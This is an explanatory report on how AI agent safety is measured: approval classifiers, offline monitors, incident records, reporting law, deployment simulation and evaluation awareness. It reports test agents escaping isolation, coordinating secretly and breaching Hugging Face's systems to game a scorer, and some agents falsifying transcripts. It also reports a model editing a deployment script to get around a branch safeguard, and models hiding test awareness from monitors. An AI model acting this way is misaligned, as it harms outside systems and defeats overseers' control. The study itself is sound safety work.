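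To measure friction, Trębacz and colleagues checked how often Auto-review accepted actions that users had approved. It accepted 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% look like false alarms by this standard, but some of those rejections may have been correct, given how readily people approve dangerous commands. Ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions, so the researchers tested those with synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager ones. That is close to the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught on real cases, but the two test sets are too different to rank the products.

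### OpenAI's monitor and the employee yardstick

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents, according to a March 2026 company account reported in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Within 30 minutes of a session ending, a model reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and assigns a category and a severity. Suspicious cases go to human reviewers. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and in five months it read tens of millions of sessions.

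About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The 1,000 can't be used as a count of near misses, because many came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's own staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. Those sessions are closer to seeded tests. IT Brief UK does not report how many of the other conversations reviewers confirmed as real problems.

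OpenAI's strongest claim is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. GovAI rightly objects that this "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases". For example, there might be 100 obvious problems and 100 subtle ones, with employees reporting 20 of the obvious ones. A monitor that caught every obvious problem but only 30 of the subtle ones would match all 20 employee reports and still miss 35% of the problems overall. The effect was milder with Anthropic's planted commands, where the classifier did better on the commands that people had refused.

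The number of reports also matters, but IT Brief UK does not give it. If employees made 10 reports and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as 26%. With 300 reports and no misses, the upper limit would be about 1%.

The claim is still useful. It would have been a serious warning if the monitor had missed several problems that employees noticed unaided, and the extra cases it found suggest that employee reports alone are incomplete. But the claim does not show what share of all problems the monitor catches, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence.

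GovAI recommends testing the whole chain with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that contain the harmful actions a monitor should catch. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how many of them the later filters pass on to a person. Each step can miss some attacks. If a monitor covers 95% of sessions and flags 90% of the dangerous ones, the filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the chain catches only about 62% of dangerous sessions. GovAI also wants companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, and it warns that all these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

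### Two monitors on the same incidents

Direct comparisons between a blocking check and an offline monitor are rare, but Anthropic made one when it investigated the break-ins during testing. It ran both on transcripts of three incidents to see what each would have caught. Neither had been running when the incidents occurred.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
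|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Each monitor would have caught two of the three incidents, but they would have missed different ones, partly because they receive different inputs. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the offline monitor treated it as one. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%. Auto mode never receives that reasoning, so the reasoning could not mislead it. In the internal research model's case, however, the written reasoning led the offline monitor to raise an alert.

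This is better evidence for combining monitors than two overall error rates would be, because it shows that one monitor can catch what the other misses. But it comes from only three incidents, all in security tests where Anthropic had asked the models to attack something. Anthropic reports that newer blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them to detect escapes of this kind.

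The Mythos 5 transcript also shows how counting blocks can overstate the number of episodes. When Anthropic resumed the session from the point of a block, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again, so a log could contain dozens of blocks from one attempted attack.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real use. In the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested.

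Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it cannot show which mode produced more harm overall. That also depends on how often Anthropic's safety pipeline flags each kind of session. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flags 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones. Then 63 of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 72 of the 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. With equal numbers of sessions, this happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic has not published the flag rates, and harm in unflagged sessions could also change the result.

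The users in the two groups may also differ. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic advised people to keep reviewing actions themselves for high-stakes work on production systems. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of which safeguard worked better.

The result fits the claim that auto mode stops more dangerous actions once a session has gone wrong. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts whether or not they succeed, a better safeguard would let more flagged sessions end without harm, which would explain the observed drop in the percentage. To test this, Anthropic would have to report blocked attempts separately from completed ones and compare similar tasks.

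It would also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions in both modes. This is difficult when harm is rare. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contains serious harm, a model grader that wrongly marks 0.4% of harmless sessions as harmful would produce about 40 false cases for each real one. People would still have to check the sessions it marks.

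## Incident records and what they leave out

Once a reviewer confirms an alert was real, somebody usually writes an incident record, which starts as a ticket and may end as a published report. Incident records are better evidence of causes than refusals or alerts, because someone has tried to find out why the event happened. They are a poor basis for estimating how often events happen, because many events never get a ticket and those that do are not a random sample.

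Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages and reached the internet.

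### From first alert to published report

Incident records leave out events that nobody noticed. Monitors alone do not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the agents' behaviour back to a near miss on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal software store. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around the same time an internal team noticed some of this activity.

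Responders can understand an alert and still dismiss it during triage. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They may have expected a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed and failed to act on several of them.

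A week later, the agents overloaded the store and it went down. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control. The responders took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. The responders had fixed a software fault, but what they had learned in June about agents working together apparently didn't reach the people who could have kept the tests from resuming.

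For Hugging Face, these earlier events were a near miss. For OpenAI they were already an incident, because the agents had breached a boundary.

An investigation can recover what triage and tickets leave out, but only within its scope. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes in training, could take weeks or months.

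OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample over-represented attackers. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had come into contact with the message board. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though a sample of 100 messages has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Any team could check its own incident files the same way, by picking events from one log and looking for them in another.

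Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It described one deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they probably didn't catch all of its errors.

Publication removes more detail. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, found that the companies had also edited their accounts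 after publishing them, in one case replacing a firm statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections. He recommends dated corrections, so that readers can see what a company knew and when.

### Why accounts of the breach differ

Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but could not name the operator. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity, which it did not at first connect with the breach. The next day, its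 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

The later accounts rest on different evidence.

| Account | Main evidence | Explanation of the agents' aim | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Actions recovered from the agent's logs and other traces | Exploring what it could do while looking for test answers | Could not see who ran the agents |
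| OpenAI | Infrastructure records, agents' reasoning and training history | Cheating by finding solutions online | Investigated itself, though outside advisers validated key findings |
| Wijk and colleagues | Transcripts with reasoning, and the message board | Mainly learning how the automated scorer worked | Did not check OpenAI's report |

The agents' aim matters because it affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents wanted answers, but not if they wanted to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues have the stronger evidence here. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the code that proves success on any task, so they had little need to steal it. But their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code, which it apparently did not do.

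The two aims would have looked much the same to Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, records that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with an apparent connection to the tests. This is why reasoning traces matter, but Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rely on voluntary, public information and usually omit an agent's reasoning because it may be sensitive.

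Early accounts also differed on whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small and obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

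### Tests that reached real systems

The breach is hard to classify as either a simulation or a real incident, because OpenAI was running a test without its usual product safeguards, but the servers and credentials at Hugging Face were real. Schneier compares it to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that escaped its author's control in 1988 and disrupted much of the early internet. He asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the US computer-crime law used to prosecute the worm's author.

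At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar cases in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic used these incidents to compare its two monitors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) cites both companies' cases as examples of agents exceeding their intended boundaries and gaining unauthorised access to external systems.

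Reviewers cannot determine how to classify such an event from the tester's intention or the agent's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended their tests to be contained, and in one of Anthropic's cases the model described its surroundings as a simulation while attacking a real system.

A single label for each incident would give some teams the wrong answer. One practical proposal is to record separately whether the task was a test, whether the affected systems were real and which safeguards were running. A team studying harm could then include the Hugging Face breach, while a team estimating how often deployed agents attack outside systems would leave it out because it happened during test runs.

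### Good evidence about causes, poor evidence about rates

OpenAI's investigation found that impossible tasks, combined with a model trained to persist, probably pushed agents towards ways around the test. No alert could have shown this cause. Across many attempts, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded behaviour similar to these workarounds.

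The same investigation gives no usable rate for deployed agents. Even the numerator is unclear, because the breach could count as one incident or as about 700 participating agents. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters.

Wijk and colleagues also give only a vague denominator, "tens of thousands" of agents launched in the tests. The 700 that joined the attack would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but only 0.8% of 90,000. Because the agents influenced one another, these were not 700 independent failures. The results don't transfer directly to products either. When OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

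A ticket for a large incident can also hide near misses that happened during it. In OpenAI's internal software store, agents replaced a trusted file with one they controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran it. At Hugging Face, the agents proposed a change to private code, and the proposal was closed before anyone merged it. Either event would deserve its own record if it had happened alone. A team that files one ticket for the whole breach would leave both out of its near-miss count.

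### Why more reports can mean better reporting

The number of tickets depends both on how often events happen and on how readily people report them:

reports = events × share reported.

Suppose one team has 100 near misses and reports 10% of them, while another has 50 and reports 40%. The first team files 10 reports and the second files 20, so the second looks twice as dangerous even though it had half as many near misses.

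English hospitals provide the best test of this problem. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million reports collected over a decade, 70.3% of which described events without harm. Using data for 2011, they compared each hospital trust's reports per 100 admissions with its death rate, adjusted for the patients it treated. They found almost no correlation (−0.01). Patient satisfaction did not predict reporting rates either.

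Workplace culture correlated weakly with the number of reports a trust received. Trusts received more reports where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Trusts that told staff about changes made in response to reports also received more reports.

The same effect appears over time as the reporting system grew. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, but by 2013 they were filing about 1.09 million a year, an increase far larger than any plausible rise in danger. Even a large reporting system can miss most harm. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier review of case notes, which found that the English system had captured only about 5% of harmful errors.

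The comparison with death rates is limited because many deaths are unavoidable even with good care. With about 150 trusts, the study could also have missed a weak relationship. Its abstract links higher reporting to fewer legal claims, but its tables show no statistically significant relationship between claims and overall reporting. Still, Howell and colleagues had good reason to advise regulators against judging hospitals by their reporting rates. They suggest using the written descriptions of incidents to learn why they occur.

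The same advice applies to AI tickets. If a company shortens its reporting form and the number of reported near misses rises, its agents may not have changed. If reports fall after it disciplines someone for approving a dangerous command, the record may simply have become less complete.

### One cause or several

Two teams with the same incidents can get very different statistics if they code causes differently. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) assembled 62 public failures of AI agents and assigned each a primary cause at one of four levels, recording any other levels that contributed.

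| Level | Primary cause | Any contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the individual agent | 84% | 85% |
| Interaction between agents | 11% | 27% |
| Human supervision | 3% | 69% |
| Operation of the whole fleet, such as monitoring and rollback | 2% | 79% |

The second column suggests that human supervision played a part in more than two thirds of the failures, though someone who sees only the primary causes might conclude that it hardly matters.

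The gap comes largely from a coding rule. Coders assigned each failure to the first level at which a working control would have stopped it, and control of the individual agent comes first. If a limit on the agent's permissions could have prevented the damage, they assigned the failure to that level, even if a supervisor also ignored a warning. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that this rule pushes primary causes towards the first level. They had expected more failures with a primary cause in agent interaction or human supervision, but report that the data did not support this.

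The second column has its own bias, because after almost any failure an investigator can argue that better monitoring or an easier rollback would have helped. A generous coder could therefore add those levels nearly every time. Language models did the coding, and the first author settled disagreements. Agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 when the same model used two differently worded prompts, but 0.64 when a model from another company did the coding. Settling the disagreements with that second model added 13 failures to the corpus, one of which the researchers later removed. The percentages therefore depend on what caused the failures and on who decides what counts as a failure.

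Under the first-level rule, the Hugging Face breach would probably count as a failure to control individual agents. A table of primary causes would then omit the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, although that was one of the clearest chances to prevent the breach. A near-miss database should include every contributing cause and the rule for choosing a primary one.

### What AI reporting rules cover

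Most legal reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. The table, based on the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, shows how the main rules and voluntary schemes treated near misses in mid-2026.

| Scheme | Near misses covered? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, only serious incidents defined by harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer to evade controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
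| AI Incident Database | Yes, including "near harm" | None, as reporting is voluntary |
| AIAAIC Repository | Yes, if the event becomes public and could cause harm | None, as reporting is voluntary |

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or a billion dollars in damage.

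Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it took effect on 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice explains this duty in more detail.

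The Hugging Face case shows how much these definitions can leave out. The agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI when they took over its software store in late June, so a duty based on serious harm would probably not have applied. It is less clear whether California's deception clause would have applied. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, but the clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

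Evidence of a near miss can also disappear before anyone looks for it. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual compromise may go unrecognised for longer. The risk is greater for near misses because no injured party is likely to prompt a search.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment treats the two as one indicator, so the number with a working channel for near misses could be lower.

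## Simulated failures of AI models compared with real deployment

Engineers can calculate a failure rate from a simulation because they know how many runs they started, whereas incident records usually don't include the total number of runs. If an agent deletes the wrong branches in 15 of 50 simulated runs, its failure rate in the simulation is 30%. How much we can infer about deployment from that rate depends on where the 50 situations came from.

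### Four kinds of simulation

The rate of a failure in deployment is the sum, over every situation the agent meets, of

P(situation) × P(failure | situation),

where the first factor is how often the situation arises and the second is how often the agent then fails. Every simulation estimates the second factor for the situations it includes. Only a replay of ordinary traffic gets the first factor roughly right as well, because it samples situations in proportion to how often they occur.

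| Kind of simulation | Source of the situations | What its failure rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario | A tester writes them | Failures in that scenario, as worded |
| Adversarial test | Testers pick cases where models tend to fail | Failures on hard cases |
| Replay of ordinary traffic | A random sample of real sessions | Failures in similar traffic after release |
| Replay of a known incident | One recorded event | The chance that the failure recurs from that point |

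A small change to a simulated scenario can greatly change how often a model fails in it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do this in deployment, because nobody knows how often real instructions omit such a restriction.

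Adversarial tests overstate ordinary failure rates by design. OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests can still show which of two models performs better on hard cases, and they can cover severe failures too rare to appear in a random sample.

If engineers restart the branch-deletion session 50 times, they learn how likely the agent is to repeat its mistake, but not how often users make such vague requests. OpenAI has replayed known cases of this kind to test new safeguards.

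### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its replay of ordinary traffic deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
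3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, have it label the replies, and record the share of bad ones as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. The team excluded Enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments and all traffic from the coding agent Codex, so the main results concern chat rather than agents.

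For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The team's analyses of earlier releases were retrospective.

OpenAI also included pre-release estimates from production-like traffic in its system card for GPT-5.5, so the method is already part of its published practice.

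### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and real rates for 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release. The rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7.

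The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common from one release to the next, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcome. In the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88 on the same scale, while the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, correlate at about 0.87.

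Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. The team compared simulation with the Challenging Prompts on harmful-content behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. The 13 cases come from three releases, with only four from GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four of those right, and the Challenging Prompts got two.

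Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concern extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on that test, so it could not predict a change, and the team counted each tie as a miss. Without those three cases, simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases.

### Where the forecasts failed

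Overall, simulation did not beat the simplest forecast for GPT-5.4, which is that nothing will change. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score, which measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66).

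The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
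| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

In the first two rows, the old rate was a better predictor than the simulation's forecast. In the last two, the simulation detected a large change that the old rate could not have revealed. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right.

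A few common behaviours dominate the overall score. Simulation's loss on fabricated facts slightly outweighed its gain on lying about tools, so this test found no overall gain (p = 0.66). That doesn't show that simulation adds nothing.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better on the behaviours that mattered, those whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of these 11 behaviours, and for only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change, and the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

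The results also changed when the team corrected its errors. With the April forecasts as registered, the comparison with the old rates gave p = 0.20. However, the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was, and correcting this raised the p-value to 0.66. Fixing a separate error weakened the evidence that simulation estimates rates better than the Challenging Prompts do, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. The team discloses these corrections and does not treat the last result as confirmatory.

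Simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. The search for new misbehaviour in step 3 has had only one success so far, a retrospective one: it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

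### Unrealistic environments and changed traffic

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. For each behaviour, this gives three rates:

- A, when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations in simulation (the forecast)
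- B, when GPT-5.4 answers its own conversations in simulation
- C, when GPT-5.4 answers real users

The total error then splits into two factors:

A ÷ C = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C).

A and B differ only in their traffic, and B and C differ only in their environment, so each comparison isolates one source of error. The two errors can cancel. If the rates for A, B and C are 20, 10 and 20 per 100,000, the older traffic doubles the rate and the simulated environment halves it, so the forecast matches the real rate despite both errors.

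The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated the replies with different software from the live product, and it has since fixed this. If that is right, later forecasts should have far fewer large errors, which step 5 will test.

The traffic error may have been small because successive GPT-5 models were similar. Williams and colleagues warn that the result is weak evidence about a model that has new tools or attracts different uses. Traffic also changes between releases. The typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's built-in instructions may explain part of this. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

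### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or querying a server, and the results depend on the state of other systems at that moment. Engineers can rarely recreate all of those conditions. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a test can reach real systems unintentionally.

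Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

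A simulated response can convince the judge and still be wrong. For example, the simulator may invent a plausible refusal where the real server would have accepted the command, sending the agent down a path it would never have taken in deployment. Comparing rates of misbehaviour in simulation and deployment is a better check. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, OpenAI says the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

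OpenAI used a similar method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote a new final turn for the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for credentials.

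In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy. This would have been a near miss in a real session if something else had stopped the deployment. The simulated attempt is evidence that Astra can take such a step in an ordinary work session, which an invented scenario could not establish.

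The judge picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, so it could tell simulated and real endings apart slightly better than chance. OpenAI treats the comparison as a signal about its internal use of Astra, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. It published the figures on release day, when there were no outcomes to compare them with.

### Public conversations as a substitute

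Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll used five OpenAI models to regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real traffic.

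The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use forecasts from WildChat to tell a common failure from a rare one, but would miss most small changes.

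WildChat is a much weaker guide to agents' behaviour. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents' work. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Outsiders also cannot see a model's private reasoning, but this seems to matter less. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

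Invented scenarios may produce a correct ranking of models even when their failure rates mean little. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models from several companies by their failures on WildChat and compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic test conversations. The rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They caution that both rankings may mainly reflect ordinary faults, such as following instructions badly, rather than the rare, severe behaviour that Petri is meant to provoke.

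### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It can bias a simulated failure rate in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects a grader, or more recklessly because it believes nothing around it is real. The security test described earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation, is an example of such recklessness.

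Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each session was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replay of traffic | Synthetic alignment tests |
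|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The model also recognised at least 99% of standard coding tests as tests. Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, so it would label some conversations as tests even in a perfect replay.

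The replays scored slightly lower than real traffic, which is odd if they are meant to be identical. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models become suspicious when tools fail or files change unexpectedly, and replays without simulated tools contain fewer of these events.

The advantage of replay is smaller for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's sessions and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and OpenAI gives more weight to the fact that the judge had difficulty telling real sessions from simulated ones. It also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic.

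When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's better behaviour was therefore not limited to sessions where it openly suspected a test. But Astra may have suspected tests without saying so, and OpenAI also found that it has more control than Sol over what appears in its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had the same problem in its own tests, where Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

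### Would the stopped action have done harm?

When a classifier blocks a command, the record cannot show what would have happened next, but counterfactual replay can be used to estimate it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies replay to a related question, whether a different action at one step could have prevented an agent's failure at a task.

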